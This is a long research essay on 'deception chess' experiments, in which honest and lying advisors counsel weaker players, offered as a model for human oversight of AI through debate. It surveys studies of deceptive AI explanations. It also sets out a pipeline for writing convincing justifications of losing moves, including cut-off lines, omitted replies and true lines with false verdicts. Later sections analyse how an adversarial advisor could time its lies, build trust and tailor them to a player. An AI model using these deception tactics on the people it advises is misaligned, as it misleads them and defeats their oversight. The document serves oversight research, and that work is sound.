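White's first big mistake came on move 17, when Adam suggested pushing a pawn to d6. Zane, the honest advisor, had found good answers to two of Black's replies but missed the third, 17...b6, which Komodo played. Zane therefore did not catch the mistake, and then recommended a follow-up that the engine rated lower than giving up the pawn.

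Four moves later, Alex had to choose between moving the queen to d3 and moving it to d5. Zane recommended 21.Qd5, and Adam seemed to agree. Aphyer privately thought Qd5 was clearly the best move, so argued against it, warning that the queen could get trapped there and that Zane was probably plotting to help Black. Alex believed this and played 21.Qd3.

Engine analysis after the game showed that the invented warning was correct. White had pawns on c4 and e4, so a queen on d5 could get back to its own side only down the d-file, and Black could close that file with 21...Be3+ 22.Kh1 Bd4. The quiet 21.Qd3 was the best move. Aphyer concluded that the largest effect of all the advice was to save Alex from a blunder that might have lost the game.

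The episode also made Alex trust Aphyer more. On another move, Zane and Adam recommended one option, Aphyer called it fine but mentioned a different one, and Alex played Aphyer's choice without asking the other two about it. Aphyer planned to be almost entirely honest and then betray Alex late in the game, in line with the theory that a liar should mix truth with lies. But Komodo gave away a pawn and a half in the opening and collapsed after move 25. Aphyer thought that fifteen more moves would quite likely have been enough for the betrayal. Alex's win therefore shows little about whether an amateur can resist a trusted liar, because the game ended before Aphyer betrayed him.

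Adam lied earlier and more openly, and lost Alex's trust. Adam recommended moving the king into the corner and kept recommending it even though everyone else thought the move was terrible. Adam explained afterwards that backing down would have looked worse, because an honest advisor has no reason to change their mind when two probable liars and a weaker player disagree. A specific refutation would have given Adam an excuse to back down, but the move was bad only for general reasons.

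Zane also had trouble being believed. Near the end, Zane recommended 30.f7, which gave up a pawn to reach a simple winning endgame, but the others were suspicious of the sacrifice. Alex played something else and still won. Zane wondered afterwards whether an honest advisor should hold back correct moves that look like lies, a difficulty that Miller and colleagues had predicted. Another forum member suggested that the advisor instead name the move they think best, admit that it looks suspicious, and offer a safer one.

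Alex won but put a 70% probability on Aphyer being the honest advisor. Besides judging the moves, he avoided risky positions and treated agreement among all three advisors as a strong signal. He often recognised that a recommended move was good even though he would never have thought of it himself. Adam, who knew more chess and had one fewer suspect, was 90% sure that Zane was the honest advisor.

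Relying on unanimity makes sense when one of the advisors must be honest, but it fails if that advisor is mistaken, as on move 17, or is persuaded to change their mind. The language-model games of Le Mercier and colleagues show the second problem clearly. Moves chosen unanimously by four honest agents lost an average of 19.4 centipawns, while unanimous choices in groups with a liar lost 80.2.

### A beginner's loss

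In the second game the player, Max, was new to chess. The opponent was the slightly weaker Komodo 10, officially rated 1400, and the advisors were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. Conor was honest, while Blake and Henri were lying. The time limit was again three hours in total.

Max had trouble with chess notation from the start. On move 2 he played a bishop move that none of the advisors seems to have suggested, and on move 15 he played ...g6 although they had told him to play ...h6. Conor and Zane both explained some notation during the opening, but he evidently needed more help with it.

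Conor won some arguments. He persuaded Max to develop a bishop before going after a pawn, and later got him to play 18...f6. But when he strongly recommended exchanging queens on move 17, Max followed Blake and Henri's advice and moved a knight instead.

By move 22 Max was winning. His knight was attacking a rook in the corner, and either queen could take the other. Exchanging queens first would have left him well ahead. Blake told him to take the rook at once, while Conor insisted that this was a horrible blunder. Max was worried about the clock and quickly played 22...Nxa1. White took his queen and checkmated him on move 34.

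The group had used only a little over two of its three hours. Zane said Max kept deciding quickly because he was afraid of running out of time later, and that Blake took advantage of this.

Max said afterwards that he was sure Blake had been lying. He may have decided this only after losing his queen, but if he suspected it earlier, he still followed Blake's advice on the most important move of the game. Alex, by contrast, won but guessed wrong about who was lying.

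Max had also misunderstood the rules and thought there was only one liar. If that were true, any two of the three advisors who agreed would include an honest one. With two liars, both could be lying, and Blake and Henri often agreed. After Zane told him about the second liar, Max correctly put 90% on Henri.

Zane found it worrying that the liars had a much greater advantage in this game than in the first. The advisors could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with Max, so they argued from general principles, and Conor found it harder to justify his suggestions that way. One reader took this as a reason to doubt debate as a safety method, since both sides can always appeal to general rules while the details of the position decide who is right. The worry is reasonable, but the games differed in several ways besides the skill gap, including having different people in every role except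 the organiser's.

### Does confusion spoil the test?

Zane listed the short clock and confusion over notation as confounders. A critic on the forum objected that these were part of what the experiment is supposed to measure, because people who supervise a very capable AI will also be short of time, unsure of the rules and confused about what is going on.

Another member, Bezzi, answered that a beginner who keeps getting the notation wrong would lose even with three honest advisors. Bezzi considered a test with a total beginner unrealistic, because nobody would give a hard programming task to a grandmother who had never written code, however good her AI advisor was.

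The critic thought it quite plausible that people today understand the skills needed to control a superintelligent system about as well as the grandmother understands programming. Advisors who know far more than the player should also expect such mistakes and prevent them, for instance by asking for a few minutes to go over the notation. It would also be useful to know if an honest advisor is afraid to ask for a pause because the player might suspect a trick.

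Zane accepted that the clock was part of the design and that "confounder" was the wrong word for it, but did not change position on the notation. Zane argued that future supervisors may not know which actions will achieve their goals, but they will know what the goals are.

Both sides have a point, and a control group would settle most of the disagreement. Some beginners would play with three honest advisors and others with one honest advisor and two liars, all under the same time limit. Losses in the first group would show the effect of confusion alone, and the difference between the groups would show the effect of the lies. If that difference is larger for beginners than for club players, confusion makes people easier to deceive, which would support the critic. Misread notation is easier to fix, because the advisors could draw arrows on a shared board.

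One reader and Zane also disagreed about time limits. The reader preferred four to six games of 20 or 30 minutes to a single game of two hours. Zane objected that advisors need time to give their advice and the player needs time to weigh it. The reader replied that a player in a hurry would consult the advisors only at critical moments, and that these are the interesting ones anyway.

### Two written debates

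Richard Willis, a strong amateur with a Chess.com rating of 2100, had argued from the start for using single positions rather than whole games. A game has only a few critical moments, so a liar might lie on only three moves in an evening's play. On 22 November 2023, he posted two positions in *AI debate* (Willis, 2023) for players rated below about 1700 on Chess.com. In each, two imaginary AIs recommended different moves, and Willis wrote the lines for all of them.

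The text of the first debate was fixed, so readers could only study the arguments and choose a move. The honest AI A recommended moving Black's queen to c5, and AI B recommended exchanging queens on b5. AI A's move was stronger, but Black stood better after either, and Willis soon regretted the choice of position.

Of the five readers who gave a clear preference, three chose the liar's move. One of the three was the strongest of the five, rated 2100 by the US Chess Federation, who found the exchange natural and thought AI A's argument against it was nonsense. Willis replied that the argument was his genuine opinion. The two moves were so close in strength that readers who chose the liar's move had hardly been fooled.

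The most detailed account came from a reader who estimated their own strength at about 1450 on Chess.com. They spent 20 to 25 minutes on the position and at first sided with AI A. But AI A supported its move with a line 18 plies long, which the reader could not check, and left out a strong bishop move that the reader had found. This seemed deceptive, so the reader switched to AI B. An engine later confirmed that the bishop move was best. AI A, the honest advisor, had lost the reader's trust because its analysis was weaker than an engine's.

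The reader also blamed the order of the text. After checking AI A's arguments closely, they were too tired to do the same for AI B, and they suspected that reading AI B first would have produced the opposite verdict. Before seeing any advice, the reader had wanted to play a knight move, and both AIs' suggestions, including the liar's, were probably better.

The difference was much larger in the second position. AI C, the honest one, recommended defending White's g4 pawn by moving the h-pawn one square, which the engine scored at +2 pawns. AI D recommended pushing the h-pawn two squares to attack at once, which scored −2. On Lichess's curve, White's winning chances are 68% after the first move and 32% after the second. Two other moves discussed scored about zero.

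Readers could ask questions in this debate, but each AI answered only the reader's questions and could not respond to the other AI. The same 1450 player tried to use this to identify the liar. They asked AI D what would happen if Black replied by moving a knight to e4 or by taking the h-pawn with the queen, and AI D had answers to both. They asked AI C about a position that could arise after AI D's move, without revealing why, and AI C truthfully called it good for White. The player also bluffed, claiming to trust neither AI and to want a quick verdict on two other moves. They then chose AI D's move, with 75% confidence that AI D was the honest one.

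The player never asked about Black's simplest reply, taking the pawn on g4. AI D had addressed this capture in its opening statement, giving a legal sequence of checks and captures that ended with White ahead in material. The material count was correct, but Black has the better position at the end of the sequence. The player accepted the argument and asked only about other replies. AI C's honest answer therefore helped mislead the player, because it described a position that Black would reach only by missing the capture.

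AI C had mentioned almost the same sequence while answering the bluff, and had judged that Black would come out slightly better. But nobody had asked AI C about AI D's move, and the rules did not allow it to volunteer an opinion. After seeing the engine's verdict, the player wrote that they could not realistically have caught the mistake, because six moves into the line they still could not see why Black was better. They guessed that catching it would have taken at least two more questions to AI C. The lie might have failed if the honest advisor had been allowed to object unprompted, so this result depends a good deal on the rules.

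### How the choice of move can give a liar away

One reader of the first debate picked the honest move largely by guessing how Willis had come up with the two options. The queen exchange looked natural and the move to c5 did not, so the reader guessed, with about 60% confidence, that Willis had thought of the exchange himself and then found the other move with a computer. Willis had actually taken the position from a book of exercises. The reader complained that such a clue would more or less invalidate the experiment, and that it was impossible to ignore once noticed.

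The clue would be stronger in a trial that used the selection rules described earlier. If the honest advisor always recommends the engine's first choice and the misleading advisor always recommends a likely human error, a player can learn to take whichever move looks less human. The experimenter can remove this clue by using a model such as Maia-2 to find positions where a person of the player's rating is about equally likely to play either move. A simpler method is to include enough positions where the natural move is also the right one.

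Another reader, rated about 1400, looked for gaps in the arguments and leaned towards the honest side in both debates. AI B assumed that White would recapture with a pawn and ignored the knight, and AI D's opening statement did not mention that the queen could take the h-pawn. But Willis had left out the knight capture only to keep the text short, and the 1450 player had rejected the honest AI A because of a similar missing reply. Willis remarked that people differed in what they found suspicious. A missing reply is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty unless both sides' arguments are equally thorough.

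Willis wrote the words of both AIs, so their style offered few clues, but neither AI could be surprised by the other's answers. The 1450 player's bluff was meant to make two separate minds respond differently under pressure. Willis admitted that it couldn't work properly, because he had guessed that it was a bluff and so both AIs "knew". Using separate people or separate programs would avoid this problem but introduce more differences in style.

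### What a better trial would need

Aphyer's accidental rescue of Alex is the best argument for giving the advisors an engine. A liar who doesn't know which moves are bad may recommend a good one by mistake, and an honest advisor without an engine may recommend a blunder, as Zane did on move 21. The label "honest" then describes the advisor's intentions, not the quality of the advice, and a few games aren't enough for such mistakes to average out.

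Some forum members expected an engine to favour the honest side, because it produces true lines of play directly, while a liar has to invent false ones in the same detail and risks contradicting them later. Adapting an engine for lying also looked like a lot of work. Someone proposed allowing each advisor about three engine uses per game, so that the liar could save them for the betrayal. Zane objected that an advisor should explain their own reasoning, but this objection is weaker if the experiment is meant to represent an advisor far stronger than any human.

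The position also has to contain a large difference that the player cannot easily see, as Willis's second position did but his first did not. Zane set out similar requirements in *Suggestions for chess puzzles*, a call for positions to use in a follow-up. One move had to be clearly better than all the others and ideally decide the game. Most of the positions should depend on long-term judgement, because players can often check a short tactical solution. Advisors rated about 2000 should nearly always find the answer, and weaker players should never find it. One commenter recommended composed endgame studies but warned that most are so hard that the advisors would have to look up the solutions.

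A full game also needs a better opponent than Komodo 12, whose position collapsed before the main liar had acted. One reader suggested an easier version of the bot that plays without its queen, because ordinary chess bots set few traps and leave all the deceiving to the liars. Another wanted to try an opponent weaker than the player, so that a loss would be strong evidence that the advice caused it, though a win would prove little. Trials on single positions need no opponent, because an engine can score the chosen move.

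Single positions also make it easier to collect enough data. Alex's one win is statistically compatible with any true winning chance from 2.5% up. Distinguishing a 50% chance of winning from a 30% chance by the usual standards would take about 93 games in each of two groups, or roughly 465 hours with four people present at two and a half hours per game. The 1450 player needed less than half an hour for a position.

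But single positions give advisors no chance to build trust, which was Aphyer's whole strategy. Zane thought the full games were more realistic because the liars had to tell the truth most of the time. A commenter on the first game argued for single moves instead, because players of a full game can learn who is honest from how earlier advice turned out, which they considered a bit unrepresentative of the real problem. A short series of positions with the same advisors, and no feedback until the end, would be a compromise.

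### Later studies

Zane later wrote that the project never got beyond two games, and no results from the puzzle version seem to exist. On 1 January 2024, Land, a chess master who had volunteered as an advisor, proposed another format but gave no results. Advisors would discuss only the quality of particular moves in set positions, the experimenter would reveal the best answer soon afterwards, and some rounds might contain no liars.

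Land's theory is that a liar could mislead people by recommending a weak move, comparing it with even weaker ones, and never mentioning the strong one. When Land shows students three moves in lessons and asks which is best, they often compare the three carefully but miss a fourth that gives immediate checkmate. This tactic should work best when the liar is the only advisor, because an honest advisor would name the missing move.

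Nobody appears to have repeated the trials with human chess players and lying advisors between 2024 and 2026. Le Mercier and colleagues used language models as players, and the human trial by Narayanan and colleagues had no lying advisors.

The largest related evidence with people comes from outside chess. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments, with 507 people, on debates in which two equally capable AI systems argue over the answer to a question. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it, a gain unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028). On related subtopics, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this is no evidence of a real gain (p = 1.0). Judges who were highly confident after a debate were more often right, unlike the player who was 75% sure of AI D.

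## How a losing move is given a convincing justification

Willis wrote the arguments for both of his imaginary AIs by hand, which is manageable for two positions. An experiment with hundreds of positions needs a program that can justify whatever losing move the selection rule picks. Nobody appears to have published such a program, but researchers who want computers to explain good chess moves have built most of the parts.

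*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) divides a good explanation into a recommended move, a predicted line of play that supports it, and prose that explains both. A misleading advisor needs the same three components, but its line of play must hide the refutation.

### Building the text around the move

The program could work as follows:

1. An engine searches the position after the losing move and produces its best line of play for both sides.
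2. The program steps through this line and scores each position with a shallow search, about as deep as the player can see. Where the score collapses, the refutation has become visible.
3. It stops the line before the refutation. Alternatively, it replaces the refutation with a reply that a human-move model considers likely, and the engine continues from there.
4. It adds a general principle that is usually true in chess and seems to fit the position.
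5. A language model turns the move, the line and the principle into a short paragraph.
6. A checker plays through the moves in the paragraph and rejects it if a move is illegal or a piece is on the wrong square.

Systems for honest explanation already do the last two steps. Bhaskar and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol explain 15,000 positions and discarded the answers that contained illegal moves or mistakes. A misleading advisor would keep the check for illegal moves and remove the check for mistakes.

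*Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) describes a similar process. The researchers collected about 25,000 comments from chess books and forums, and kept 10,000 after removing poor ones and any that contradicted the engine. They split each comment into single claims, which a language model rewrote as fluent commentary. Some of the rejected comments praise a blunder. An experimenter could use these for a misleading advisor, because they give reasons for bad moves that a human annotator presumably believed.

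Kramnik's losing capture against Anand, 29.Nxd4, can illustrate the forms a misleading justification takes. When the exchanges end with 34.Bf1, White's extra pawn is one of two neighbouring queenside pawns that no black pawn can stop, but Black refutes the line with 34...Ne3.

| Form | What the advisor could tell White | The flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off line | "The exchanges end with 34.Bf1, and you are a pawn ahead." | The line stops one ply before the refutation. |
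| Omitted reply | "If Black attacks your b-pawn with 34...Rb1, your rook defends it." | The advisor discusses a natural reply and leaves out the winning one. |
| True line, false verdict | "After 34...Ne3 35.fxe3 fxe3, you are a bishop ahead and should win." | The material count is right, but Black's pawn becomes a queen. |
| Principle that does not apply | "Two connected passed pawns usually win an endgame." | Black's pawn gets there first. |
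| Worry that cannot be checked | "If you leave the pawn on d4 alone, it will become a monster." | The advisor gives no line that the player could test. |

A player can expose the cut-off line by asking what Black plays next. The omitted reply is harder to catch because the player has to think of the missing move. Even a careful check of every move doesn't expose the true line with a false verdict, which is the form the liar used in Willis's second debate.

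An invented worry is the easiest justification to write, and it works best against the sound alternatives to the losing move. But the worry can turn out to be correct, as Aphyer's warning about the trapped queen did, so the experimenter should have an engine confirm that the discredited move is sound.

### Matching the honest advice

Players who cannot judge the move may still notice that the false paragraphs are shorter, more confident or end their lines sooner. Players who learn to spot such differences will appear to be good at oversight without having judged any chess. The same program should therefore produce the honest advice, starting from the engine's best move or another sound move. It should cut honest lines to the same lengths as false ones and sometimes replace the opponent's best reply with one a human might play. The same language model should then write both texts from the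 same instructions.

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compared matched honest and deceptive explanations of news headlines. GPT-3 completed both "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because..." five times for each headline, and the study kept one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines. The two sets did not differ significantly in word count, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, but a test on only 28 pairs can miss a moderate difference. A stricter check for chess advice would be to train a program to guess which texts are false without seeing the board. If it does better than chance, the texts contain clues to which ones are false.

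The experimenter also has to be sure which answers are true. An earlier version of the study by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, included trivia questions, and one of its examples lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true, although flight recorders are orange. Chess mostly avoids this problem because an engine can check every move.

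Matching handicaps the honest advisor, which could normally show the whole line and answer any question about it. If the program shortens the honest advisor's lines to match the misleading advisor's, the experiment will understate how much honest advice can help.

### A story about the move

The weakest part of the pipeline is turning the engine's output into a written justification. An engine produces scores and lines of play but gives no reasons for them. Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Hallucinations on the Board* that engines have largely solved the problem of finding strong moves but not of explaining them. A language model therefore makes up a justification to fit the move, whether the move is good or bad.

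*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) reports that a model basing its commentary on an engine's scores discussed shifts of 0.1 to 0.3 that human commentators ignore, and missed sacrifices and quiet winning moves that barely changed the score. An honest advisor often most needs a good explanation for moves like these, while a losing move that wins a pawn immediately is easier to praise.

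Hebbar and colleagues measured how accurate such explanations are. They asked language models to explain 325 moves to an intermediate player, split each commentary into small factual statements, and had GPT-5.4 check these with engine and board tools. In 200 of the positions, Maia-2 had predicted that people would make a mistake, so these positions resemble the ones a misleading advisor would choose. The last two columns give a score from 0 to 100 for recognising bad moves, which is high only if the model catches most bad moves and rarely criticises sound ones.

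| Model | False statements, no tools | False statements, with tools | Spotting bad moves, no tools | Spotting bad moves, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 12.5 | 97.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 22.2 | 93.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% | 22.2 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% | 23.3 | 64.3 |

Two smaller models without tools, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, got 44.1% and 55.5% of their statements wrong. The real error rates may be higher, because the checker missed 21% of 29 errors that four human players had all confidently identified. Newer models probably make fewer errors.

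The models rarely put pieces on the wrong squares when they had tools. The remaining mistakes were mostly tactical, such as overlooking a defence or inventing a forced sequence. The checker in step 6 would not catch these, because the moves are legal. They might do no harm in a misleading text, but in an honest one they could make a careful player reject a sound move.

A language model cannot judge the texts reliably without an engine either. GCC-Eval, a 2025 method in which a language model rates commentary, gave a relevance score of at least 4 out of 5 to 39.8% of the commentaries in which at least half of the statements were wrong.

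Bhaskar and colleagues tried to close the gap by connecting Leela's network directly to a small language model, so that the model's text can draw on the network's internal signals as well as its scores. Their model, QUEEN, then trained on its own explanations. In each round it analysed the positions after its best candidate moves and combined the results into an explanation of the original position. Its estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697 in seven rounds. The ratings for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro were 2071 and 2201.

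But QUEEN learned its style of explanation from GPT-5.6 Sol and then from itself, so its explanations are still not a record of why Leela prefers a move. It also explains moves it picked itself, so how well it would defend a losing move chosen by someone else is unknown.

The figures for spotting bad moves suggest withholding the engine's scores from the language model that writes the advice. GPT-5.4 identifies nearly every bad move when it has the scores, and may hedge or hint at the problem. Without them it misses most bad moves, so it can write about a bad move in the same tone as a good one. The checker can verify legality and piece positions separately.

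### Do reasons make false advice more persuasive?

Danry and colleagues tested this with 589 people, who rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72.

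Deceptive explanations also moved people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison, and the difference may partly reflect people's initial ratings, because someone whose first rating is roughly right has more room to move when the advice is wrong.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) had a language model justify right and wrong answers to exam-style questions using the same templates. Smaller models checked that each text followed its intended style, and the researchers removed the least trustworthy texts. Each of 205 participants then rated their trust in 40 answers, 30 of them wrong. When participants said they based their rating on the explanation, their trust averaged 4.53 out of 7 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to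 chance.

The comparison covers only people who relied on the explanation, so it leaves out those who recognised the error from their own knowledge. It also measures trust rather than decisions, and has no control group without explanations. The most persuasive texts tended to combine citations or statistics with a neutral tone, while flattery and emotional language generally did worse. For chess, this favours a dry paragraph with a concrete line of play.

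Conversations can persuade people even more. In Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, students answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the last conversation, the model always disagreed with the student. Students adopted its answer 95% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, and 61% of the time if it had been wrong in all four. About 40% would have switched by chance.

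The model was about as persuasive when its last answer was false (82%) as when it was true (76%), and the difference was not significant. Students who had seen it fail repeatedly could not tell whether it was making mistakes or misleading them on purpose.

Without feedback, people could not tell good advisors from bad ones. They followed an always-wrong model 48% of the time and an always-right model 38% of the time. So researchers who withhold results until the end of a chess experiment should not expect players to work out who is lying from the advice alone. In another of the four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that a conversation was much more persuasive than a single line naming the answer.

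In the closest chess study, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used only correct advice. They gave online workers simple puzzles about forks and pins. After a wrong move, the program recommended the right one with no explanation, an empty explanation ("This move is the most advantageous"), or an informative one that named the tactic. The three groups gave similar ratings for satisfaction and for how well the program explained its moves.

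When the help stopped, the average score fell by 21% in the group that had received empty explanations and rose by 2% in the group that had received informative ones. The scores combine speed and accuracy, and the researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as incomplete, too slow or full of mistakes, so the size of these changes is uncertain. Still, the players did not notice when explanations were empty. An experimenter could measure how much a detailed justification adds by including a group that receives empty explanations for losing moves.

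### Advisors that choose their own answers

In the experiments by Danry, Fan and Jones and their colleagues, the researchers chose the wrong answers and a language model only defended them. An advisor built from a selection rule works the same way. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, instead studied a model that gave its own answers. Each of their 192 participants discussed four difficult questions with GPT-3.5, knowing it was right most of the time. The questions covered law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, and the researchers picked them so that the model's answer was right on exactly three of the four.

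The participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after the conversation, less than the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the model's answer. They moved towards its answer about half as far when it was wrong as when it was right, so they detected some errors.

How well a person scores by always agreeing with the model depends on the design. If the researchers assign the model the right answer half the time, always agreeing scores 50%, which leaves plenty of room for careful judgement to do better. If the model chooses its own answer and is usually right, always agreeing scores well. Recchia and colleagues also point out that a model may argue poorly for an answer it would not have given, especially if its training rewarded truthfulness.

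*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) used a design in between. It gave a language model a hidden goal, such as getting the user to hire the weaker candidate or choose a fund with high fees, but let the model choose its own tactics. Among the study's 120 participants, those who faced the model without any safeguard made the decision that matched its goal 65.4% of the time. This figure may overstate the model's influence, because some of them might have made that decision anyway.

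### When reasons help people catch the error

Explanations sometimes protect people from accepting an AI's wrong answers. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. On easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. On hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they were given explanations, and the explanations helped more when they were easier to check. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced how often they accepted wrong ones. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit.

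Chess is hard enough that explanations can help in this way, but they help only if checking them exposes the mistake. In a cut-off line, every move is legal and may be sensible, so a player can check the whole line and find nothing wrong. A true line with a false verdict does expose the mistake, but only to someone who can judge the final position.

Badly reasoned lies are less effective. In the 2024 version of their study, Danry and colleagues found that people believed false headlines 0.35 points less when a deceptive explanation's reasons did not support its conclusion than when they did. Of the ways to justify a losing move, citing a principle that does not apply is the most vulnerable to this, because a player may ask why the principle matters in this position.

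Knowledge of the subject also helped in the experiment by Fan and colleagues. When people relied on what they already knew, they trusted right answers (5.76) more than wrong ones (4.47), but they did so for only about a fifth of the wrong answers. People's own assessment of their knowledge is not a safe guide either. Danry and colleagues found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it more after a deceptive explanation.

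Recchia and colleagues showed half of their participants the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. These participants did better on the questions the model got wrong, but not significantly better overall (73% against 69%), and their stated confidence was less accurate. The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which participants answered correctly even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, participants had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies to different questions, or both.

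A conversation therefore gives a lying advisor more chances to persuade the player than a fixed paragraph does, but it also gives the player more chances to catch a contradiction, for example by asking what Black plays next.

Wachowiak and colleagues added a second, weaker language model that read the conversation and privately warned the user about manipulation. This cut the share of users who made the decision the first model promoted from 65.4% to 30.4%. It also made users 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right decision when their advisor was honest. In chess, a second program could name the replies that the advisor left out. It might have more trouble with honest sacrifices, which are easy to mistake for tricks.

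## How well built-in errors stand in for an adversary that chooses them

A misleading advisor can be built from a selection rule and a program that writes justifications. The experimenter decides in advance how much a move should lose, how often the advisor lies and what sort of argument it uses. A capable adversary tries to make the player lose, and chooses for itself when, where and how to mislead. Researchers run oversight experiments to learn how people would cope with such an adversary, so they need to know whether each difference between it and the experimenter's advisor makes players look safer or more vulnerable than they are.

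### Choosing the moment

The simplest built advisor lies at a set rate, say once per game at a random move. Suppose a game contains 40 positions where it could lie. In 4 of them the player has a 50% chance of accepting the lie, and in the other 36 the chance is 5%. One lie placed at random succeeds with probability

$$\frac{4 \times 0.50 + 36 \times 0.05}{40} = 9.5\%$$

Against the same player, an adversary that recognises the four vulnerable positions waits for one of them and succeeds 50% of the time. The random liar would need about seven attempts to have an even chance of succeeding at least once, and by then a player who had rejected several bad recommendations would probably have stopped listening.

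The adversary does not need perfect judgement to gain from this. If it identifies three of the four vulnerable positions, mistakes three others for vulnerable ones, and lies in one of those six at random, it succeeds 27.5% of the time.

*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* found that timing matters when a strong chess engine helps a weaker one. One well-timed move from the strong engine did more than five moves at random moments, which raised the weaker engine's average score only from 0.51 to 0.585. A single move at a random moment raised it to 0.512. Most moves in a game matter little, so help at a random moment is mostly wasted. Timing probably matters even more for a lie, because the player also has to accept it.

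People's willingness to accept a false answer also varies a lot by question. After four exposed errors, the language model that Jones and colleagues tested still persuaded 61% of students on the question they had felt least sure about. In a later experiment, the last question was instead the one each student had been most confidently right about, and the model persuaded only 21%. The experiments used different students, but a gap this large suggests that an adversary should lie where the player is unsure.

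Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, studied the same choice in international politics, where using a double agent or a cracked code risks exposing it. In Axelrod's model, it is best to wait until the stakes pass a threshold, but holding out for the perfect occasion can be a mistake. In an example with a die, acting on the first roll wins $7 on average, waiting for a three or more wins $8.25 on average, and insisting on a six loses $3 on average. The liar in the *Deception Chess* game who saved the betrayal for late in the game also waited too long.

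Axelrod also points out that when the stakes are about the same at every stage, as under some treaties, neither side has a reason to save its surprise for a particular moment. An experiment made of single positions with similar stakes likewise removes much of the adversary's advantage, so its results are weak evidence about situations where the stakes vary.

Lying at a set rate therefore makes players look safer than they are, and an experimenter can measure by how much. If 100 players each receive lies in 8 of the 40 positions and honest advice in the rest, every position collects 20 responses to lies. The experimenter then picks the positions where players accepted the most lies and tries the same lies there on new players. New players are needed because, with only 20 responses each, some positions will look vulnerable by luck.

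### Planning over a game

Most of the selection rules score one move at a time, and the steering rule looks ahead only to the player's next mistake. An adversary can prepare a lie many moves ahead. It might recommend sound moves that lead to an attacking position and justify two of them by saying that active pieces matter more than pawns. It could then use the same principle, which the player has now seen work twice, to justify a losing sacrifice.

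Trust built in this way can be valuable, as Sobel would predict. On questions that students felt sure of, Jones and colleagues found that a model that had been right four times led 67% of them to abandon a correct answer, compared with 21% for a model that had been wrong four times.

But the students seemed to trust the model readily from the start. In the first conversation of two other experiments, before the model had any record, they accepted 57% of the false answers it argued for. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these advisors starts high and falls when people see errors. If that holds for chess, an adversary gains less from a long period of good behaviour than from not being caught before the lie that matters.

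An advisor that doesn't plan its lies understates the danger of one that does, but only in full games, since a single position leaves nothing to plan. To isolate the effect of earlier advice, an experimenter could stop a game when the advisor lies and show the position, with the same recommendation and text, to new players who haven't seen the earlier moves. If the players who played the full game up to that point accept the lie more often, the earlier advice made the difference.

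### Knowing this player

Human-move models and the Leela odds bots are both designed around the average player. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of the bots' games, notes that a bot could in principle use one opponent's past games to predict that person's mistakes more accurately.

The average rate at which built-in errors fool players can be much lower than the rate for an adversary that chooses its errors. Suppose lie A fools 50% of attacking players and 10% of cautious ones, while lie B fools 10% of attacking players and 50% of cautious ones. With equal numbers of each kind of player, either lie fools 30% overall. An adversary that knows which kind of player it is advising can choose the more effective lie each time and fool 50%.

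Real players are unlikely to divide so neatly, and attempts to model individual players from their games have gained little accuracy unless the player had thousands of games on record. An advisor that talks with the player can also use other evidence, such as which replies the player asks about, which they never mention, and how quickly they agree. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI assistant free to choose when to answer wrongly lowered the scores of small trivia teams. It did more harm when it had a better model of the team, and the teams lost trust in it too late to prevent the damage.

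The bias again makes players look safer than they are, though nobody seems to have measured by how much in chess. A fair test would use each player's answers from the first half of a session to choose a lie for that player. In the second half, each player would randomly receive either that lie or one chosen for someone else. Both groups would then face lies of the same general quality, so any difference would come from how well the lie fit the player.

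### Picking a move for its argument

The built advisor picks a losing move and then looks for arguments in its favour, but sometimes there are few. Jones and colleagues report that some of the false answers they assigned to advisors were hard to defend coherently.

An adversary can instead search for the losing move that comes with the best argument. Suppose a position has three losing moves, which players would accept 30%, 25% and 10% of the time if an advisor recommended them without an argument. With the best available argument for each, the rates become 35%, 30% and 55%. The third rises most because the move begins a long line of captures that leaves the player ahead in material but in a lost position. A rule that picks the most natural-looking move chooses the first and succeeds 35% of the time, while the adversary chooses the third and succeeds 55% of the time.

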